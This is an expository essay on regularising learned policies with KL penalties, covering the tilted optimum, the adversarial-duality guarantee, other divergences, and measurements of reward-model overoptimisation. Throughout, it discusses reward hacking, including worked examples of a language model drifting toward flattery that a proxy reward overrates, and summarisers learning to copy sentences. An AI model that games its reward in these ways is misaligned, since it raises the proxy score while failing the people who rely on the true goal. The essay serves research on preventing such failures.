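# Choosing a regulariser for learned policies: KL penalties, the base policy and the capacity of the policy class

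## What regularising a policy means

In machine learning, regularisation means limiting how closely a model fits its training signal. In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the training signal is a reward, a number that scores what the policy does. Developers regularise a policy because the reward is rarely a perfect measure of what they want, and a policy that maximises it may behave badly. The most common method subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from one the developers already trust. Other methods keep each training step small or limit which policies the model can represent.

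Chat assistants are the standard case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings, and the language model was then trained to increase its predicted scores. Reward models were right about 70% of the time when tested on labellers whose rankings had not been used in training. Human labellers agreed with one another only 73% to 77% of the time, so this was close to the best accuracy that could be expected. Still, a policy trained on such a score for long enough has many chances to find outputs that the reward model misjudges.

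### The basic terms

A *policy* gives a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a probability close to one.

The *true reward* is what the designers want, and the *proxy reward* is the imperfect measure that training maximises. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or fail to raise it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at one point, but the robot scores a point only for the attic. If the robot stops cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen and cleans the attic instead, it gains a proxy point and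 loses a true one. Skalse and colleagues also mention a less artificial case, in which a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

The *policy class* is the set of policies that a given model and training method can produce, and its *capacity* is how large that set is. A robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms has eight policies to choose from. If its battery lasts for only one room, it has four: clean nothing, or clean any single room. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *unhackable* if they never rank two policies in the class in strictly opposite orders. Over the eight policies, the attic-only proxy and the true reward are hackable, as the last paragraph showed. Over the four policies they are unhackable, because no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Shrinking the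 class removed the hackability without changing either reward function, which is why limiting capacity counts as a kind of regularisation.

The *occupancy measure* is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. If the robot scrubs the kitchen floor at its first and third steps, and each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, then scrubbing the kitchen floor has an occupancy of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. A policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the occupancy. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected total reward under any reward function.

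The *base policy*, also called the reference policy, is the fixed policy from which the penalty measures distance. For InstructGPT it was the model after supervised training on the contractors' example answers. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base policy is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. It need not be a "base model", which is what people who work on language models call a model fresh from pretraining.

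That leaves the distance itself. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy) of a trained policy $\pi$ from a base policy $\pi_0$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The fraction is the *density ratio*, the trained policy's probability of an output divided by the base policy's. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the trained policy's own outputs, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the base policy is a fair coin and the trained policy lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51 nats, so the divergence, unlike a distance, depends on their order.

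Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so developers use samples. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that they sample text from the trained policy, score the same tokens under both models, and take the difference in log-probabilities. These differences add up over the text, so a 200-token answer that drifts by 0.05 nats per token has moved 10 nats in total. A *KL budget* is an upper limit on that total.

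### Five choices in one formula

With these terms, the regularised training objective fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\;-\;\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_0)$$

Here $r$ is the proxy reward and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is its average under the policy. The designer chooses everything else in the formula. The divergence $D$ may be KL or one that penalises large density ratios more heavily, and it may compare, for example, the probabilities of single actions or the occupancy measures that result from them. The designer also chooses the base policy $\pi_0$, the penalty strength $\beta$ and the policy class $\Pi$. Many people never think of $\Pi$ as a choice because the model's architecture and the training method determine it.

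### What the KL-penalised optimum looks like

When $D$ is the KL divergence and $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, the problem has an exact solution, and much of the theory in this field starts from it. The steps below follow *Learning When to Think* (2026). Fix one prompt and write the objective out in full:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The probabilities must sum to one, so add a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint. Then differentiate with respect to the probability of a single output $y$ and set the result to zero:

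$$r(y)-\beta\big(\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_0(y)+1\big)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for the log-probability gives

$$\log\pi(y)=\log\pi_0(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\beta}-1\Big)$$

The last bracket is the same for every output, so after exponentiating it is only a constant factor, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes its value. The result is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

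In words: take the base probability, multiply it by exp(reward/beta), and rescale. People call this an exponential tilt of the base policy.

A zero derivative does not by itself prove a maximum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short identity that does:

$$\beta\log Z-J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The right-hand side is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ is $\pi^*$. So the highest possible score is $\beta\log Z$, and only the tilted policy $\pi^*$ reaches it.

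Suppose a summarising model has three possible outputs for an article: a faithful summary, a copy of the first sentence, and a paragraph of flattery that the reward model overrates.

| Output | Base probability | Proxy reward | Optimum at beta = 2 | Optimum at beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summary | 0.70 | 1 | 0.559 | 0.021 |
| Copied sentence | 0.29 | 2 | 0.382 | 0.066 |
| Flattery | 0.01 | 5 | 0.059 | 0.913 |

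At beta = 2 the multipliers are $e^{0.5}$, $e^{1}$ and $e^{2.5}$, or about 1.65, 2.72 and 12.18. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 1.154, 0.788 and 0.122, and dividing each product by their sum, 2.064, gives the fourth column. The resulting policy is 0.08 nats from the base policy. At beta = 0.5 the multiplier for flattery is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which more than offsets its low base probability, and the policy is 3.95 nats from the base policy.

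This calculation doesn't use the true reward. At beta = 2, flattery stays at 6% because the base policy seldom produces it and the penalty is fairly strong. A brilliant summary with the same base probability and proxy reward would also end up at 6%.

If the base policy gives flattery a probability of exactly zero, the tilt leaves it at zero, since the tilt only multiplies base probabilities. With base probabilities of 0.70, 0.30 and 0, the optimum at beta = 0.5 is 0.24, 0.76 and 0, and flattery would stay at zero even if its proxy reward were a million. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes the reason, which is that a policy that puts any probability where the base policy puts none has infinite KL divergence from it. An output with some base probability, however small, keeps some probability at the optimum.

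For language models, an output with exactly zero probability under the base policy is mostly a theoretical case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a language model usually gives every token some probability, although the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. A high enough proxy reward can offset that small probability. If the base policy makes one output a million times likelier than another, the tilted policy makes them equally likely only when the second output's proxy reward is higher by beta times the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8 beta.

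In practice, training also falls short of the optimum given by the formula. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues estimated this optimum for a small model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) by drawing many samples from the base policy and reweighting them. Their trained policies were well below the optimum after two million training samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

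### Penalties, limits and moving references

A penalty lowers the policy's score as it moves away from the base policy, while a hard limit forbids it from moving beyond a set distance. For a fixed reward the two are nearly interchangeable. In the example above, capping the divergence at 0.08 nats gives the same best policy as a penalty with beta = 2. The results differ when the reward changes. If the reward model's error grows until flattery scores 50 instead of 5, the best policy under the same penalty produces almost nothing but flattery, whereas under the cap flattery cannot rise above about 7%, whatever its score. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes used a method between the two. They raised beta when the measured divergence was above a target and lowered it when it was below, because runs with the same beta could end at quite different divergences.

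A second distinction, between keeping a policy close to the base policy and keeping it close to its own previous version, causes more confusion because both can involve a KL penalty. Two widely used training algorithms, TRPO and PPO, limit how far the policy moves from its version before the latest update. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced TRPO, starts from a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, then replaces it with a hard limit, which allows larger steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, mainly clips the ratio between new and old probabilities and offers a KL penalty as an alternative. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample reproduces the gradient of the clipped version exactly.

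These limits keep each update within the range where data from the last policy are still a good guide, but many updates can still move the policy a long way. Suppose each update to the summariser solves the penalised problem at beta = 2 but treats the latest policy as the base. Each update then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/2}$, so four of them multiply by $e^{2r}$, which is the tilt for beta = 0.5. None of the four updates moves the policy more than 0.36 nats from the one before, but together they move it 3.95 nats from its starting point, with flattery at 91%.

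Developers often use both devices. Ziegler and colleagues trained with PPO, which kept each update small, and also subtracted a penalty for distance from a fixed base policy. From here on, "KL penalty" means one measured from a fixed base policy, unless the text says otherwise.

### Where the KL penalty came from

The idea is older than language models. In KL control, a branch of control theory that took shape in the late 2000s and early 2010s, an agent maximises its reward while staying close to a prior policy. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mulling and Altun (2010) worked on robot learning and limited how much information a policy could lose in an update. As van Hoof (2017) describes it, their method bounds the relative entropy between successive distributions over states and actions, so the reference moves with the policy. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016)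 kept the reference fixed. They trained a network on existing melodies and froze a copy of it, then used reinforcement learning to teach a second network some rules of music theory while penalising its divergence from the frozen copy. They did the same for strings that encode molecules. They chose this approach partly because hand-written rewards are often incomplete or wrong. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 with rewards learned from human judgments, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT, with a penalty at each token.

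### Why the question is still open

The researchers who made the KL penalty standard gave sensible reasons for it. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps outputs varied, stops the policy from leaving the range where the reward model is valid, and, in their style tasks, keeps the text coherent and on topic. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues said only that it was there "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Neither paper offers a theorem about the true reward. They could hardly have done so, because what Skalse and colleagues describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking appeared about six months after InstructGPT.

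Early results were mixed. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers with a KL penalty, and the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones by wide margins, and the researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was quick. Whether this counts as reward hacking is debatable, since the copied summaries were also usually accurate. But the researchers had not intended it, and the penalty, though good at keeping text fluent, did nothing obvious to prevent it.

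Later theory supports the practice only in part. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has. Many recipes for reasoning models have since dropped the penalty. Practitioners who still add a KL term can write down exactly which policy it favours, but they may not know what it protects against.

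## Deciding what kind of robustness is wanted

People who add a regulariser usually want a robust policy. Researchers use that word for several different properties, and a method that secures one may do nothing for another. Four of them matter when the worry is an imperfect reward:

- Good results under the worst reward in a stated set. The designers list the true rewards they consider possible and judge each policy by the one under which it does worst.
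- A cap on bad outcomes. The trained policy may produce a bad output at most, say, twice as often as the base policy.
- Guaranteed improvement. The trained policy earns more true reward than the base policy.
- Correct ranking. The proxy and the true reward are unhackable, so they never rank two policies in opposite orders.

Suppose an assistant answers questions about medicines. A useful answer is worth 1, a vague answer is worth 0, and a harmful answer costs 10. The designers don't know the cost of harm and think it could be as high as 50. They can choose between three policies:

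| Policy | Useful | Vague | Harmful | Average reward if harm costs 10 | Average reward if harm costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Bold | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.60 | -0.60 |
| Cautious | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The cautious policy has the best worst case and meets any cap on harmful answers, but it earns less true reward than the base policy. The bold policy improves on the base policy, but it triples the rate of harmful answers and has the worst result if the penalty for harm is 50.

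Now suppose that the proxy counts only useful answers. Both the proxy and the true reward then rank the bold policy first, the base policy second and the cautious policy last, so they are unhackable over these three policies. A developer who picks the policy with the highest proxy reward still gets three times as many harmful answers, because correct ranking protects only the average reward.

A designer has to decide which property they want before choosing a regulariser. Someone who can't accept any rise in harmful answers wants a cap, and may prefer the cautious policy even though it is less useful. Someone who must show that training helped wants guaranteed improvement. The KL penalty has an exact worst-case guarantee, which is easy to mistake for one of the other kinds.

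### A KL penalty as a game

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which set of rewards the worst case ranges over. Imagine an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the true reward. Let $d(y)$ be the amount by which the proxy overrates output $y$, so that the true reward is $r(y)-d(y)$. A negative $d(y)$ means that the proxy underrates the output. The adversary may choose any $d$ for which the base policy's average of exp(d/beta) is at most 1:

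$$\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{d(y)/\beta}\le 1$$

The worst such choice costs the policy exactly its KL penalty:

$$\min_{d}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-d]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

To see why, notice first that the adversary should use the whole allowance. If the sum is below 1, raising every $d(y)$ by the same small amount is still allowed and lowers the policy's reward further. So take the sum to be exactly 1. Then the numbers $q(y)=\pi_0(y)e^{d(y)/\beta}$ are positive and add up to one, which makes $q$ a policy in its own right. Solving for the perturbation gives $d(y)=\beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$, and the policy's average loss is

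$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,d(y)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

The last term is never negative, so the loss can't exceed the KL penalty. It reaches the penalty when $q=\pi$, which means that the worst perturbation is

$$d(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

This is an instance of convex duality, the fact that a convex function equals the highest of the linear functions below it. For each allowed $d$, the policy's average loss is a linear function of the policy, and the KL penalty is the highest of these functions. Since the equation holds for every policy, the policy that maximises the penalised reward also does best against the adversary.

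For two actions that are equally likely under the base policy, with rewards 1 and 0 and beta set to 1, the tilt formula gives the trained policy probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. The density ratios are 1.462 and 0.538, and their logarithms, 0.380 and -0.620, are the worst-case perturbations. Subtracting these from the rewards leaves 0.620 for both actions, so the trained policy's worst-case expected reward against this adversary is 0.620. The base policy's is 0.5. A policy that always takes the better action has a proxy reward of 1, but the adversary can reduce this to about 0.307.

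The two perturbed rewards are equal because, at the optimum, the worst perturbation is the reward minus a constant, which makes the adversary's reward the same for every action. The agent then has no reason to prefer one action over another. Brekelmans and colleagues call this the indifference condition, a familiar property of equilibria in game theory. Every policy, including the trained policy and the base policy, therefore earns 0.620 under the adversary's reward, so the trained policy has no guaranteed improvement over the base policy.

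Under other rewards in the set, the trained policy can do worse than the base policy. Suppose the proxy overrates the action it scores higher by 0.6 and underrates the other by 1.727. The true rewards are then 0.4 and 1.727, which is just inside the set. The trained policy earns 0.757, which is above the guaranteed minimum of 0.620 but below the 1.064 that the base policy earns.

The guarantee also covers suboptimal policies. If the true reward is in the set, any policy earns at least its average proxy reward minus beta times its KL divergence. A developer can estimate both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from samples.

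In a task with several steps, the condition on the perturbations applies separately in each state. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world where an agent gains 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the reward for moving up or down towards the water. With a strong penalty, the agent can withstand a strong adversary but scores lower on the penalised objective, while with a weak penalty it goes almost straight to the pill and can withstand only a very weak adversary.

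### Where the protection ends

The condition on the adversary is a sum of positive terms, so no single term can exceed 1. For any one output this means

$$d(y)\le\beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The set allows the proxy to overrate an output by at most 0.69 beta if the base policy produces it half the time, 4.6 beta if it produces it one time in a hundred, and 13.8 beta if it produces it one time in a million. Each thousandfold drop in base probability adds only 6.9 beta. As the previous section showed, 13.8 beta of extra proxy reward also cancels a million-to-one preference in the base policy. The guarantee therefore stops applying at about the point where the penalty stops restraining the policy, and the trained policy starts to produce the overrated output often.

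For text, the relevant probability is that of a kind of output. Any particular 200-word reply is extremely improbable, so on its own it has a very high limit. But if the reward model overrates all flattering replies by the same amount, their probabilities add up, and the limit depends on how often the base policy flatters.

The average of $d$ under the base policy also can't be positive, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. A proxy in the set that overrates some outputs must therefore underrate others. A proxy that overrates one output by any amount and is exactly right about the rest is outside the set.

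That sounds worse than it is. Adding a constant to the reward changes no policy, so one can shift the error down until it fits and then subtract the same constant from the guarantee. For any error $d$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{true reward}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\beta\log\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{d(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the proxy overrates a one-in-a-million output and scores every other output correctly. If the error is 10 beta, the last term is only 0.02 beta, which hardly matters. The term rises to 0.69 beta for an error of 13.8 beta, and to 6.2 beta for an error of 20 beta. As the error grows further, the guarantee falls by almost the same amount.

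The summarising model from the previous section shows both regimes. Suppose its proxy rewards are correct except for flattery, which has a proxy reward of 5 but a true reward of 0. The base policy then has a true reward of 1.28.

| | beta = 2 | beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proxy reward | 1.62 | 4.72 |
| Minus the KL penalty | 1.45 | 2.74 |
| Minus the correction for the error (guaranteed true reward) | 1.24 | 0.04 |
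| Actual true reward | 1.32 | 0.15 |

At beta = 2, the limit for flattery is 9.2, well above the actual error of 5, and the guaranteed reward is close to what the policy actually earns. The policy did improve in this case, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that, since 1.24 is below the base policy's 1.28. At beta = 0.5, the limit is 2.3, the proxy reward nearly triples while the true reward falls sharply, and the guarantee is almost worthless.

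The usual measurements can't establish whether the errors of real reward models lie in such a set. Accuracy, such as the 70% for InstructGPT's reward models, measures how often errors occur, but the bound depends on their size. A developer could draw outputs from the base policy, have trusted people score them, and estimate the average of exp(d/beta), but a few rare, badly overrated outputs can dominate that average. Ten thousand samples have about a 1% chance of including any given one-in-a-million output, so the estimate could look excellent while missing the error that matters most. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, the average is infinite at every beta and the bound gives no guarantee.

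The duality specifies exactly which reward errors a KL penalty protects against, but it doesn't establish that a reward model's errors are of that kind. I would not rely on it for a learned reward without independent reason to think the worst errors are bounded.

### Other penalties, other sets

A designer can also start from the reward errors the policy should withstand and derive the penalty from them. For Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of tasks with states, actions and rewards, *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that planning for the worst reward in a set is the same problem as planning with a regulariser. The penalty on a policy is the largest average loss that any error in the set can cause it. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) gives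 an extended account.

Suppose the designers believe that the list of reward errors in each state has a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) of at most $\alpha$. The penalty that protects against errors of this size is $\alpha$ times the Euclidean length of the policy's list of action probabilities. It is smallest when the policy chooses all actions with equal probability, and it doesn't involve a base policy. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the best policy under this penalty always takes the better action if $\alpha$ is 1 or less, and takes it 69% of the time at $\alpha=2$.

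The correspondence is less simple for the penalties used in practice. Derman and colleagues recover the KL penalty from a set in which each action's reward can vary independently, but the set's limits depend on the policy. In the two-action example with beta = 1, the reward of the better action could fall by at most 0.380, the logarithm of the trained policy's density ratio. Brekelmans and colleagues derive a larger set, which for KL depends only on the base policy and beta, so a designer can write it down before training. It includes the overrating of 0.6 described above, which the smaller set excludes. Both sets have the same worst case and lead to the same trained policy.

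The set of rewards can change even more when the penalised objective changes only by a constant. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's choices. With a fixed number of actions, entropy equals a constant minus the KL divergence from a uniform policy, so the bonus favours the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform base policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that the entropy objective equals the worst case over a certain set of rewards. They illustrated the result with a choice between two actions worth 2 and 1.

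Brekelmans and colleagues object that this set doesn't describe what a designer would call robustness. When they redo the analysis with entropy, the worst perturbation never lowers a reward, so the policy is protected only against rewards that turn out higher than expected. The original reward isn't in the set, and a stronger entropy bonus can appear to make the policy less robust. In the two-action example with rewards 1 and 0, the entropy objective is 1.313. If that were a guarantee, the policy would be sure of receiving 1.313 even though neither action has a reward above 1. The objective exceeds 0.620 by the constant log 2. Measuring divergence from a base policy removes this constant, and a stronger penalty then protects against larger errors, as expected.

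*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) shows that for any set of rewards, there is some reward function for which maximum-entropy training gives the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. The proof takes this policy and uses the logarithm of its probabilities as the reward, so finding the reward requires solving the robust problem first. The existence of such an equivalence therefore can't justify a regulariser by itself. The designer also needs to know that the set contains the errors they are worried about.

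Brekelmans and colleagues extend their analysis to alpha-divergences, a family that includes KL at alpha = 1. At alpha = 2, the penalty is half the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the density ratio under the base policy. With that penalty, the two-action example gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and both perturbed rewards are 0.625, almost the same as before.

The difference is largest for rare outputs. For any of these divergences, the largest overrating that the set allows for an output equals the penalty on a policy that always produces it. If the output has base probability p, this limit is beta × log(1/p) under KL and (beta/2) × (1/p − 1) under half the chi-squared divergence. When p is one half, the limits are 0.69 beta and 0.5 beta, so KL covers slightly more. When p is one in a million, they are 13.8 beta and about 500,000 beta. A designer who mainly fears rare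 outputs with wildly wrong scores therefore has good reason to consider divergences other than KL.

### Tests with altered rewards

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved the duality for a broad class of objectives, including ones for imitating an expert. They also showed that a regularised policy is always optimal for the adversary's reward, a result they call striking. For the common penalties, this doesn't distinguish the regularised policy from any other, because a step in their proof shows that every policy earns the same under that reward and so is optimal for it, as in the two-action example.

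Their experiments come closer to the practical question. They trained agents on a deliberately altered reward and tested them on the true one. In Pendulum, where a controller has to swing a pendulum upright, they added a random amount centred on 5 whenever the true reward was -5 or lower, which made poor positions look much better than they were. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged body learns to run, they added about 3 whenever the true reward was 0 or lower. They trained with soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, at several strengths of the entropy bonus. In both tasks, some entropy gave a higher true reward than none, but too much lowered it, as happened at a strength of 1 in Pendulum and 2.5 in HalfCheetah.

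This is evidence that regularisation can help when the training reward is wrong, but the theorem doesn't fully explain it. The alteration only makes the reward too high, and errors of that kind lie outside the theorem's set unless one adds the correction term. The entropy bonus may also have helped in other ways, such as by improving exploration. The experiments pull the policy towards random behaviour, whereas a language model's base policy is already competent, so we can infer little from the best regularisation strengths about the right beta for a chat assistant.

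Eysenbach and Levine tested agents on four simulated control tasks, using the worst reward from the researchers' own set of rewards. Standard and maximum-entropy training both did well on the original reward, but only maximum-entropy training did well on the worst one. That worst reward is the original reward minus the logarithm of the policy's probability for the action taken. Its average is the average original reward plus the policy's entropy, which is what maximum-entropy training maximises. The experiment therefore confirms that the algorithm works as intended, and it would have been surprising if standard training had done better.

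Kleuker, Plaat and Moerland (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization in Policy Mirror Descent*, ran more than 500,000 training seeds on small tasks, varying two regularisers together, one that modifies the reward and one that keeps each update close to the last policy. The two could partly replace each other, but good performance depended on the precise combination of strengths. The researchers use "robust" to mean that an algorithm still works when its settings change, which is different from all four goals above. Their result still matters for the worst-case guarantee, because beta also determines which errors the guarantee covers. A developer who tunes beta until training runs smoothly has changed the guarantee too, probably without intending to.

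### When the environment changes

Everything so far assumes that the reward may be wrong but actions have their expected effects. The assumption about actions is reasonable for a chat assistant writing a single answer, since adding a token to a text has a known result. It is less safe for an agent that uses software or deals with people.

Derman and colleagues show that uncertainty about the effects of actions calls for another term in the penalty. With Euclidean limits on both kinds of error, the penalty in a state $s$ is

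$$\big(\alpha_r+\gamma\,\alpha_P\,\|v\|\big)\,\|\pi_s\|$$

Here $\alpha_r$ limits the errors in the reward, $\alpha_P$ limits the errors in the probabilities of reaching each next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later steps. The list $v$ contains the expected future reward from each state. The penalty grows with future reward because a mistaken model of the environment can then reduce the total reward by more. An ordinary penalty on action probabilities has no term that depends on $v$.

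The equivalence saves a lot of computation. On a five-by-five maze, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and in 54.8 seconds by solving for the worst case directly, and the values agreed. However, their convergence proof requires the permitted error in the environment to shrink as the discount factor approaches one, so long-horizon tasks get the least protection against such error.

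Eysenbach and Levine found that an entropy bonus alone can give some protection against changes in the environment if the agent trains on a different, more pessimistic reward. This reward is the logarithm of the original reward, which must be positive, plus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. Computing that term generally requires a good model of the environment. They acknowledge that the method covers a different set of changes from the sets used in earlier work on robust control, and that maximum-entropy training may not be robust to those earlier sets.

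In their experiments, maximum-entropy training helped, but only against a limited range of disturbances. A simulated robot learned to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers then searched for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. Both methods succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, because it had learned many routes to the hole. Both failed at larger shifts. In a separate task, the researchers moved a puck partway through an episode, and only the policy with the largest entropy bonus coped with the bigger disturbances.

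## What a KL penalty guarantees, and when it fails

The worst-case guarantee in the last section holds only for reward errors in a particular set. Most people who add a KL penalty simply want the true reward to rise, or at least not collapse, as training increases the proxy reward. Whether that happens depends on how common very large errors are and whether the errors are related to the true reward.

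### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, credit Korbak and colleagues with an argument for the penalty that does not depend on errors in the reward. Korbak and colleagues view training with a KL penalty as Bayesian inference with the base policy as the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. The tilt formula is the same calculation if exp(reward/beta) is treated as the likelihood.

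Suppose a base policy answers complaints politely 60% of the time, curtly 30% and rudely 10%, and customers accept these answers with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Let the reward be the logarithm of the acceptance probability, and set beta to 1. The optimal policy is then polite 77.1% of the time, curt 21.4% and rude 1.4%. Sampling answers from the base policy, showing each one to a customer and keeping only the accepted ones would give the same mixture. Lowering beta to 0.5 gives the acceptance probabilities more weight relative to the base policy. They are then squared, as if two customers had independently accepted each answer, and the share of rude answers falls to 0.2%.

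Without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. For example, a model rewarded for mentioning Paris could write the same sentence about Paris every time without losing any reward.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. If developers want a model of human writing or knowledge, they want some variety, and the Bayesian posterior is a natural target. If they want an agent that makes decisions, the best action usually isn't random, and a developer who wants ten different answers could reward the differences directly. On this second view, the penalty is a convenience that keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for developers to keep the reward model up to date. A defender of the penalty can reply that people may never learn to score some answers reliably, such as complicated claims about the world, and that staying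 close to existing text then protects against bad feedback.

The Bayesian argument identifies the policy that training aims for, but it assumes the reward is sound evidence. In the earlier summarising example, the reward model's error about flattery counts as strong evidence for flattery. Bayes' rule does not correct for strong but misleading evidence, so the effect on the true reward has to be measured.

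### Measuring the true reward as KL grows

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive because each point on a curve needs many human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard in place of humans. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy with the gold model.

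They optimised either by reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

Best-of-n has a KL divergence that one can work out on paper. Rank all possible answers by proxy score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no two answers tie, the best of n draws lands near u with density $n u^{n-1}$, whereas a single draw has density 1. That density is therefore the density ratio, and averaging its logarithm gives

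$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-4 costs 0.64 nats, best-of-1,000 costs 5.9 and best-of-60,000 costs 10.0. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

In both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves fit the gold score well when they plotted it against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. With a and b as fitted constants, which differ between the two methods,

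$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and falls more gently, losing all its gains at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, best-of-n peaks at a KL of 4 nats, or about 150 samples, and choosing from more samples makes the answers worse.

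Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its score also began to fall at a higher KL. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, which increases KL without adding optimisation, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot with very little KL. A limit of 10 nats that is much too loose for best-of-n may therefore be conservative for PPO.

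### A penalty or an early stop

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with KL penalties of various strengths. At any given KL, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised run but the same gold scores. In their setup, the penalty made the gold score level off sooner, which had the same effect on that score as stopping the unpenalised run early.

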